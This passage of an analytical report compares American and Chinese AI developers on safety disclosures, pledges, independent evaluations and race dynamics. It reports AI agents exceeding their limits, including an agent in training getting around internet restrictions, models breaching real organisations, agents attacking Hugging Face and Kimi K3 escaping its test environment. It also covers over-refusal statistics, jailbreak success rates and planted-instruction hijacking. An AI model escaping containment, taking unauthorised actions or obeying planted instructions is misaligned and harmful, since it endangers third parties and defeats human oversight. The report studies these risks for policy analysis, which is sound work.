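| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
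| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The five American companies average 1.78 points and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for most of the difference. The American average without them is 0.99, and xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba. So the Index is stronger evidence about those three leading developers than about American companies in general. It also leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, which makes the strongest Chinese models.

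The Index seems to reward companies somewhat for publishing in English and joining Western initiatives. Its information-sharing indicators include signing the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, reporting to a G7 scheme and answering the institute's own survey, but not signing the Chinese industry commitments. The reviewers did give Chinese companies a little credit for signed pledges elsewhere. The institute tried to reduce the bias by giving every reviewer a summary of the relevant Chinese rules, and it acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor safety work from poor disclosure.

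Removing the information-sharing grades would hardly change the result. Converting the table's letters back into points gives Anthropic a lead over Z.ai of about 2.0 points with those grades and 1.9 without them. But the objection also applies to other areas, because reviewers can't give credit for a test or framework they have never seen.

The best check is the current harms area, which depends least on what companies publish. Four of its nine indicators use results from safety benchmarks, which anyone can run. Z.ai and Alibaba do much better in this area than in others. Each gets a C-, one point behind Anthropic and ahead of Meta and xAI. So the Index probably exaggerates how much more dangerous the Chinese companies' models are in ordinary use. But these benchmarks mostly test everyday behaviour, so they can't show that the companies have privately prepared for severe risks.

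### How Western promises changed in 2026

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It now promises only to consider a pause, and its decision depends partly on what competitors are doing. According to the Index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts".

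Anthropic's change can be defended on the grounds that if the most careful developer stops alone, others may reach the same capability with fewer precautions. But every developer can use this argument, and if all of them do, none will stop. The condition also weakens the pledge when it is most likely to matter, since companies tend to approach dangerous capabilities at about the same time.

A few months later, two of these companies did pause some of their work. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after the attack on Hugging Face, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. That same month, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

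OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, the company paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. Later in the autumn, the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a system card.

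These pauses show that a company can stop without a firm pledge. But they came after the harm, were mostly short, and ended when the company itself decided it was ready. A framework is supposed to trigger a pause earlier, when tests show a model is approaching a dangerous level.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor would address one of the main criticisms in the Index, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, as part of the debate on slowing down AI development. In *AI #195*, Zvi calls OpenAI's evaluators "somewhat embedded", which suggests their access is limited.

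### Has a Chinese company held back a model for safety?

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had partners test the model, strengthened its controls and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights.

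Two weeks is enough to fix some flaws, but many organisations take longer to update their software. OpenAI and Anthropic have placed lasting restrictions on their most capable hacking models, and customers have to register to use them. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general release. Z.ai can't impose such limits after publishing a model's weights, so its delay gave defenders a head start without reducing what attackers could eventually do.

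On 24 October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and training environments while keeping general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Removing the material protects an open model better than training it to refuse, because users can train refusals away fairly easily but would have to teach missing skills from scratch. The protection is incomplete because general coding skills include much of what a hacker needs.

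Moonshot also said it generally aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This seems to be the closest any leading Chinese developer has come to a public threshold. But the threshold rises as the best models improve, so as long as American models are far better at hacking, Moonshot could release much more dangerous models than K3 and stay within it. The threshold also does not distinguish between closed and open models. If Anthropic lets a few approved companies use a hacking model and Moonshot later publishes an equally good one, criminals get an ability they did not have before.

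Tencent also reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber and biological abilities would soon be strong enough to do real harm. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model at about the same time without publishing the weights, but there is no evidence that it withheld them for safety rather than to earn more.

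The timing suggests the government had some influence. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and restrictions on tools that look for software flaws. Moonshot announced its changes the following week and Tencent announced its own in November, though Z.ai's delay came two months before the proposal. Publishing weights makes them available abroad, so companies that do this had good reason to remove those skills before the rules became final.

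None of these companies has announced a pause in training. All of the known precautions concern cyberattacks, and no Chinese company is known to have taken similar precautions against biological weapons or loss of control.

### Why do Chinese companies publish less?

Limited money and staff are part of the explanation, especially for start-ups. Human uplift trials and long hacking tests are expensive, and DeepSeek has a small fraction of Anthropic's employees. But Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, has no framework and didn't answer the survey. xAI has plenty of money and did worse than Alibaba. Writing down which test results would stop a release also costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

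Another explanation is that followers expect someone else to meet new dangers first. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has said Chinese developers may still need to advance further. Moonshot's aim follows the same logic. Relying on others is reasonable for learning what models at a given level can do, because American system cards give everyone else several months' warning. It works less well for loss of control, since a developer's agents can misbehave on its own computers whatever a rival learned earlier. It also fails for open release, for the reason given above.

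Open release rules out parts of a Western framework, such as promises to monitor users, block suspicious accounts or withdraw a model. Open release also has political support in China. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* describes it as a geopolitical position for the country and estimates that about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones. A company that set strict limits on its weights could therefore seem to work against national policy. But Meta and OpenAI have published both open models and frameworks, and developers who can't withdraw a model have more reason to test it before release.

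State direction explains more of the difference. American companies developed their frameworks partly because no law set rules for them, while Chinese companies are used to waiting for the regulator. Chinese companies often follow draft regulations and voluntary standards before these become binding, according to the Index's summary of Chinese rules, so they may see less need to make promises of their own. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told AFP that Chinese policy focuses on present-day harms and treats AI as something like electricity or the car, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*. If companies take their priorities from the state, they will put more work into content and child safety than into biological weapons risks. The Index's reviewers said that, as a strategy for highly advanced AI, this deference to the state is "complete passivity".

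The government can also make companies publish less. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said included only publicly known flaws. The company later removed the list and said future findings would go through state databases. Colville takes this as a sign that disclosure depends on the government even when a company is willing to publish.

Chinese companies may do more safety work than they publish. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Zhipu (Z.ai) said it had released the same version of its flagship model that went through its final safety evaluations, which implies that it ran some. In 2026, the institute's reviewers also credited Zhipu with some measures against threats from models used inside the company. ByteDance has set up a new safety department. CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of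 them medium-risk, but *ChinAI #351* notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results it has published.

Unpublished safety work can still make a model safer, but it can't reassure a rival government, and other developers can't learn from it. There is also some evidence that not much of it exists. Thorough testing of K3 for cyberattacks before release would presumably have shown Moonshot that the safeguards let the model attempt them, but Moonshot removed those skills only from the next model.

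State direction and the habit of following seem to explain the difference best, and both could change quickly. In July, President Xi Jinping urged support for open source and, in the same speech, called for monitoring and early warning of AI risks, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). If regulators asked developers for dangerous-capability tests before a release, the large companies could probably produce them within months, but it is less certain that they would publish the results. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects that after a major security incident, Beijing would be more likely to restrict open releases than to share what had happened.

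## How do Chinese models do in independent safety tests?

In most independent tests, Chinese models help with harmful requests more often than Claude and GPT models do. But results vary widely between Chinese developers, and Alibaba's Qwen has scored above models from Google, Meta and xAI. A good score means less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

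### Refusals, filters and planted instructions

In a misuse test, testers ask a model for harmful things, such as help with a cyberattack, and count how often it complies. They often repeat the requests with jailbreaks to see whether the model still refuses.

Agent hijacking is a different danger because it harms the user. An agent reads emails, websites and files as it works, and an attacker can plant instructions in them. NIST warns that an agent following these instructions may leak its user's private data or run malicious software.

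Developers protect against misuse in two ways. They train the model to refuse, which changes its weights, and they can run separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. CAISI calls these programs system-level safeguards. People who download an open-weight model get only the trained refusals, unless they add their own system-level safeguards.

### CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore don't reflect any filters in DeepSeek's own app.

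R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, but it did far worse than the American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The 12-fold figure doesn't show the underlying rates, which could be 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%.

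DeepSeek has since replaced all three models. CAISI also compared only one Chinese developer with the two American ones that tend to do best on safety. A wider test from the same autumn, using a Stanford benchmark, shows how much that choice matters. The table gives the results, as reported in Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

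| Model | Developer | Average | System and operational risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The five American models average 0.74 and the three Chinese ones 0.61. That difference is much smaller than the one between OpenAI and xAI, or between Alibaba and DeepSeek. Alibaba did better than xAI, so comparing only those two would make Chinese models look safer than American ones.

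### GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen in 2026

The most detailed newer test is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026). CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, which plant instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. It then used a program to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second result comes from a single scenario, which CAISI ran five times.

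GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. CAISI sent it 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits, it never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that refused such tasks a quarter of the time would have only about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten (0.75¹⁰).

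GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so this result doesn't show how useful they would be.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's newer model, V4 Pro, in 98–100% of attempts, using requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On this evidence, DeepSeek's safeguards were no stronger in May 2026 than when CAISI tested R1-0528.

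*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on another open model, includes a comparison of three of the main Chinese families on the same agent tasks:

| Share of tasks refused | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests from the user (194 tasks) | 71.6% | 69.6% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Harmful instructions planted by an attacker (40 tasks) | 22.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
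| Harmless requests (57 tasks) | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

K2-Horizon's developers ran these tests, but their own model came last in both harmful categories, so they probably didn't rig the comparison. Some of the differences are small. GLM-5.2 refused four more of the 194 harmful requests than Kimi K3 did, and three more of the 40 planted instructions.

DeepSeek V4 Flash refused more than half of the harmful requests in this test, while V4 Pro's safeguards failed almost completely when Struppek and colleagues tested them. These are different models, but the testers also differed in how hard they tried to get around the safeguards. A model can refuse most direct requests for harmful help and still be easy to manipulate.

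GLM-5.2's results are harder to reconcile. CAISI's public attacks never hijacked it, yet it refused fewer than a quarter of the planted instructions in the *K2-Horizon* tests. The two evaluations used different attacks and different scoring. An agent that ignores a planted instruction and carries on with its work hasn't been hijacked, but it may not count as having refused.

Qwen did better in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which used 9,415 test cases in Chinese. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 gave unsafe answers far less often than DeepSeek-V3.2 (23.6%) and Kimi K2.5 (28.4%). Kimi refused almost three times as often as DeepSeek but still gave more unsafe answers. It evidently refused many questions it could have safely answered and failed to refuse many harmful ones, so a high refusal rate alone is poor evidence that a model is safe.

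MiniMax also did well in a test by Holistic AI, which sells AI oversight tools. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that MiniMax M2 matched or beat Claude and GPT models, while some jailbreaks worked on Kimi and Qwen models more than 70% of the time. Qwen's safeguards may therefore work well against ordinary requests but be much weaker against determined users, although the two tests covered different versions of the model.

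### Kimi K3 and the missing filters

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to attack. Their simulated network had no active defenders, so real networks would often be harder to attack.

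The American models in the same evaluation also carried out the attacks, and did so more successfully, but the testers had switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure the most they could do. The versions on sale have these safeguards on, so the evaluation provides no evidence about how often an American model would refuse the same tasks for an ordinary customer.

The American models' capability scores overstate what the public can get from them, because the filters would block at least some of the work. K3's scores are close to what anyone can get by downloading it. For a criminal without special access, the American lead in hacking skill may therefore be much smaller than the gap in scores, or may not exist.

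CAISI used the opposite arrangement when it tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2. It left the American models' filters on and ran the Chinese models without any, as someone who downloaded them would. This is a fair comparison of the risks to the public, but a less fair measure of how carefully each company trained its model, because a filter may have stopped requests that the American model itself would have answered. To separate the effects of training and filters, CAISI would also have to run the safeguard tests on American models without filters and on Chinese models through their developers' own services.

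### Chinese tests of Western models

Chinese testers mostly get similar results to American testers, which suggests that the American results aren't simply due to bias against Chinese models. Concordia AI, a Chinese tester, assessed models from 15 developers around the world in the third quarter of 2025. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for safeguards, and that a fifth of all the models scored below 60.

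Concordia also tested honesty, because a model that misrepresents its abilities or actions would be harder to control. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50, so low scores aren't limited to one country.

In February 2026, Tong and colleagues in Zeng Yi's group in Beijing published tests that also favoured Anthropic. Claude models almost never gave harmful responses, with or without jailbreaks. Most other leading models were also safe without jailbreaks, but jailbreaks made some of them much less safe. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale failed in 11.67% of cases even without a jailbreak, which the researchers took as a sign of possible structural defects in its safeguards.

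Not every ranking puts American models first. *DeepSight* (2026), which uses the Shanghai laboratory's definition of frontier risks, placed Kimi K2 Thinking slightly ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The best and worst of its 14 models were only about 13 points apart, and models that did well on one risk often did badly on another. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* concludes that results also depend on the language, whether the model works with text or images, and the scoring method.

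CAICT has tested mainly Chinese models. In July 2025 it rated two high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable". According to ChinAI, it also found that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced three times as much harmful content under attack. In CAICT's joint test with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, 6% of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which a tester who reads only the final answers would miss.

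### The case for and against open weights

All these scores describe a model as its developer released it. CAISI calls its results for open-weight models a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models, because it tested only prompts, and users can also alter the weights to remove refusals.

CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, the US military academy, reports that removing refusals from the largest models is an uncertain process that often makes them perform worse. A model as large as Kimi K3 also needs expensive hardware. But an attacker can rent the hardware, and only one person has to succeed before others can share the altered copy.

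Closed models aren't secure either. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes weaknesses in the safeguards of every system the institute had tested, though some took up to 40 times as much effort to bypass as others. But a developer can fix a closed model's safeguards for every user, and can't change the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. UK AISI therefore warns that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

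Open release undermines a model's refusals more than its resistance to hijacking. Users may want to remove refusals, which protect other people, but they have every reason to keep resistance to hijacking, because it protects them from attackers. CAISI's good hijacking results for GLM-5.2 are therefore useful to a company that wants to run the model, even though the company could learn little from the refusal results about what criminals can do with the same weights.

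The best argument for open weights is that defenders can use them too. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because more tightly restricted American models were less useful, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. An investigator has to ask about malicious code and methods of attack, so filters meant to stop criminals can also block the investigator. A company that runs an open model on its own machines also doesn't have to send evidence of a break-in to an outside AI provider.

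Developers of closed models could answer that they can give less restricted access to trusted defenders only. That would remove much of the advantage, but only if defenders could get access within hours of an attack and if smaller and foreign organisations also qualified. Even Hugging Face, a well-known American company, found the restricted models less useful when it needed them.

Outsiders can also examine an open model without the developer's permission. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI had less freedom with Kimi K3, whose weights weren't yet public.

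Political censorship can also be removed. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Researchers derived another model from it, which said that evidence showed such camps existed. Some people may welcome this, but other users can remove safeguards against helping with weapons in much the same way.

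The Hugging Face case is a good reason to publish some capable models, but not necessarily the most capable ones. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation even though it was well behind the best American models at hacking. If a developer held back a model much better at attacks than anything already public, defenders would therefore lose little as long as they could get vetted access to it.

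### Models that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, models from both countries escaped environments meant to contain them. Frontier Security, an American company, said in August that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment and reached the internet, but had not tried to break into anyone's systems. Frontier ran the test alone, although some reports placed it at UK AISI, which had supplied only free software and blamed Frontier's settings (Insurance Journal, 2026). Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did break into outside organisations' systems. In UK AISI's own tests in July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, according to Last Week in AI. The institute said that these attempts failed and that it knew of no real harm, as quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). The American record is worse so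 far, but Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents involved unreleased models or deliberately lowered safeguards, while anyone can use the K3 that Frontier tested.

### Rival testers and political answers

The governments that publish the best-known results are also competing in AI. When CAISI released its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. According to NIST, CAISI's tasks include protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring American dominance of international standards. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten Chinese infrastructure.

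CAISI's motives are a reason to check its choice of models and its headlines, but not to dismiss its figures. Struppek and colleagues found the same weakness in DeepSeek's models, and so did Chinese testers. CAISI also published results favorable to a Chinese company, including GLM-5.2's perfect record against public hijacking attacks.

Political censorship adds to the confusion because CAISI's summary of its DeepSeek evaluation lists the models' repetition of Communist Party narratives as a shortcoming alongside jailbreaks and hijacking. CAISI scored them separately, so readers can leave out the political results without changing the others. In a later test, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English. That matters to people who want accurate answers about Chinese politics, but it has no bearing on whether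 the model would help with a cyberattack, which is a good reason to leave the political results out.

China's national standard counts some political answers as safety failures, so an American model tested against it could lose points for answering a question that a Western tester would want it to answer. An overall safety score from either country is hard to interpret unless the tester also publishes results for each type of risk.

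## Would slowing down for safety hand the lead to the other side?

A six-month lead would let American developers work at half speed for about a year before Chinese developers working at full speed caught up. They could probably slow down for longer, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models that their own progress would slow too. It is less clear that the United States would use its lead this way. The officials and executives who want a larger lead rarely say how large it would have to be.

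### A model of cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of a race in which teams can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

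A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance of success times what a rival's success is worth to it. To win instead, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and it can then expect almost *s* − Δ. So it will cut corners to win if

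*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

If the leader's safety level is above Δ/*e*, the follower has a reason to overtake the leader. The leader therefore sets its safety level at the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. A more cautious leader would lose the race. If it chose a safety level of 0.8, for example, the follower could win with a level just below 0.5. The follower would prefer this because winning has an expected value of almost 0.5, compared with 0.4 for coming second (0.8 × 0.5).

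A larger lead or lower enmity can therefore produce the same level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but this calculation uses only the follower's. For the present race, this implies that how much China would mind an American victory matters more than how much Americans would mind a Chinese one.

### Why knowing the score adds danger

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know about capabilities. In the version above, every team knows every team's capability. In another, each team knows only its own, and in a third, no team knows any, even its own. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners.

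| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows only itself | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A race is always safest when the teams don't know how close it is, because each team then knows that cutting corners on safety will add risk but may not change the result. Once two teams can see that they are nearly level, each knows that a small cut in safety could win the race.

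By this reasoning, a public ranking that shows a narrow gap makes the race more dangerous. But rivals need to know something about each other before they can make an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With the figures in the first row, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% when teams have no information, and from 42% to 67% when they have full information. The contest between the United States and China involves about a dozen companies, so a two-team model probably understates the risk.

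The model assumes that one team wins everything, once, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some safety work also makes a product better. Teams in the model can't slow down, watch how a rival responds and speed up again. The follower's capability doesn't depend on the leader's, which is wrong for developers who train on their rivals' outputs. Nobody knows how to convert a six-month lead into a value of Δ, so a government can't use the model to work out how safe its lead allows it to be. The model is still useful for checking whether a policy that widens the lead might also raise enmity.

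### Amodei's limit

Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer, because models increasingly help to build their successors. His second is the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

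Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, while training continues. He links the phrase to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: evaluators who work inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

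Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons: Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. He supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express).

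*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, calls it an unresolved tension that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could do both if its lead grew because China slowed down, but widening the lead by building better models faster would use up the time that slowing down is meant to create.

Amodei also has a stake in the result. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown that kept companies in their current order would benefit the one in front. That is a good reason to let outsiders set and check the pace, but it doesn't affect Amodei's claim about the lead, which anyone can verify with arithmetic.

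### How long would a six-month lead last?

Let *L* be the lead, in months of progress at the normal American pace. Let *p* be the leader's pace and *f* the follower's, both as fractions of that normal pace. Each month the follower gains *f* − *p* months of progress, so it draws level after

*L* / (*f* − *p*) months

The table uses a six-month lead, in the middle of the range that the evidence supports for the second half of 2026. The last column shows how much later the leader reaches its final level than it would have at full pace. That delay is the time it has gained for safety work.

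| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Months until they are level | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 6 | 6 |
| Half | Full | 12 | 6 |
| Stopped | Three-quarters | 8 | 8 |
| Half | Three-quarters | 24 | 12 |
| Half | Half | Never | No limit |

If the follower stays at full pace, Amodei's limit holds exactly. Whether the leader halves its pace or stops, it gains six months of extra time, equal to its whole lead but only half the minimum he hopes for. If the follower slows to three-quarters of its full pace, a leader at half pace gains a full year.

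These figures assume that both sides keep a constant pace, that their normal paces are equal, that every leading American developer slows down, and that nobody makes a sudden breakthrough. China's pace could be faster or slower than America's. Chinese models have gained about 12 points a year on Epoch AI's index since January 2025, or 17 counting only from December 2025, compared with 14 for the American frontier. If the American developers slowed to half pace, a six-month lead would disappear after about 17 months at the 12-point Chinese rate, or about eight months at the 17-point rate.

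The starting lead is uncertain too. ChinaTalk adds two months to the usual estimates because American companies wait longer to release finished models. If the leader slowed to half pace while the follower continued at full pace, an eight-month lead would last 16 months.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

People who fear a slowdown usually assume that Chinese developers would carry on as before. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries is that China would win if America slowed down. ChinaTalk argues the same side in detail, using an analogy with cycling. A rider close behind another faces less wind and can keep up with much less effort, which racers call drafting. Chinese developers draft by distilling American models, copying techniques that have already worked, and buying training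 data after it gets cheaper.

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting, instead of six to seven. This gives some support to the three-quarters figure in the table. Over 24 months, a follower at three-quarters pace makes 18 months of progress, so it loses six months, about as many as ChinaTalk thinks drafting saves China. A follower that has caught up has nobody left to draft behind, so it would probably have lost most of that help by then.

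The calculation could overestimate how long the lead would last. Chinese developers would keep everything they have already learned, and an American developer that slowed down would still release models for them to study. The 13-month figure also depends on a rough conversion from compute to months. But even a small slowdown by the follower would make the lead last longer. At 90% of full pace, the follower would take 15 months to catch a leader at half pace, compared with 12 months at full pace.

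The method of slowing down also matters. If the government limited the compute that American companies could use for training, their lead would shrink less than one might expect. Halving that compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months, by the Institute for Progress's conversion. ChinaTalk expects such limits to reduce the lead but not eliminate it.

American companies could also keep building at full speed but wait longer to release each model. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities would grow as fast as before. The delay would probably preserve the real lead, since Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. However, Chinese models would appear to be catching up in public rankings even if they weren't, and politicians might well react to the rankings. Later release also wouldn't prevent accidents inside a company, where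 the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

MTS Live's *America First* reaches a similar conclusion, that slowing the development of American models would probably slow open models elsewhere too. It bases this on Kimi K3, which in its view borrowed at least something from American models. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that China would simply take the lead. But it doesn't show that the lead is safe however long a slowdown lasts, because Chinese developers have also invented techniques that American companies now use and would still make progress.

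### Could automated research make a small lead decisive?

The best reason to fear losing even a few months is that AI could speed up AI research. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and need six more months of normal progress to build models that double the pace of research. At full speed, the Americans reach that level in six months and the Chinese in twelve. By the time the Chinese reach it, the Americans have spent six months at double speed, so their lead has grown from six months of normal progress to twelve. If the Americans had worked at half pace instead, both sides would have reached that level in the same month.

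So slowing down for a month just before such a level could set the leader back more than doing so at another time. But once the leader gets there, it has a new reason to slow down, because it needs time to check systems that are helping to design their successors. Its rival still needs six months to reach the same point. Amodei believes this kind of acceleration has begun. If he is right, slowing down now would use the lead when it is most valuable for safety. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people.

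A Chinese developer with an equally good model would also have fewer chips to run it on, so it would have fewer automated researchers. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". Its forecasters expect China to try to catch up by stealing methods and finished models, but not to fully close the gap. If they are right, a slowdown that left America's chips in place would put much less at risk than the doubling example suggests.

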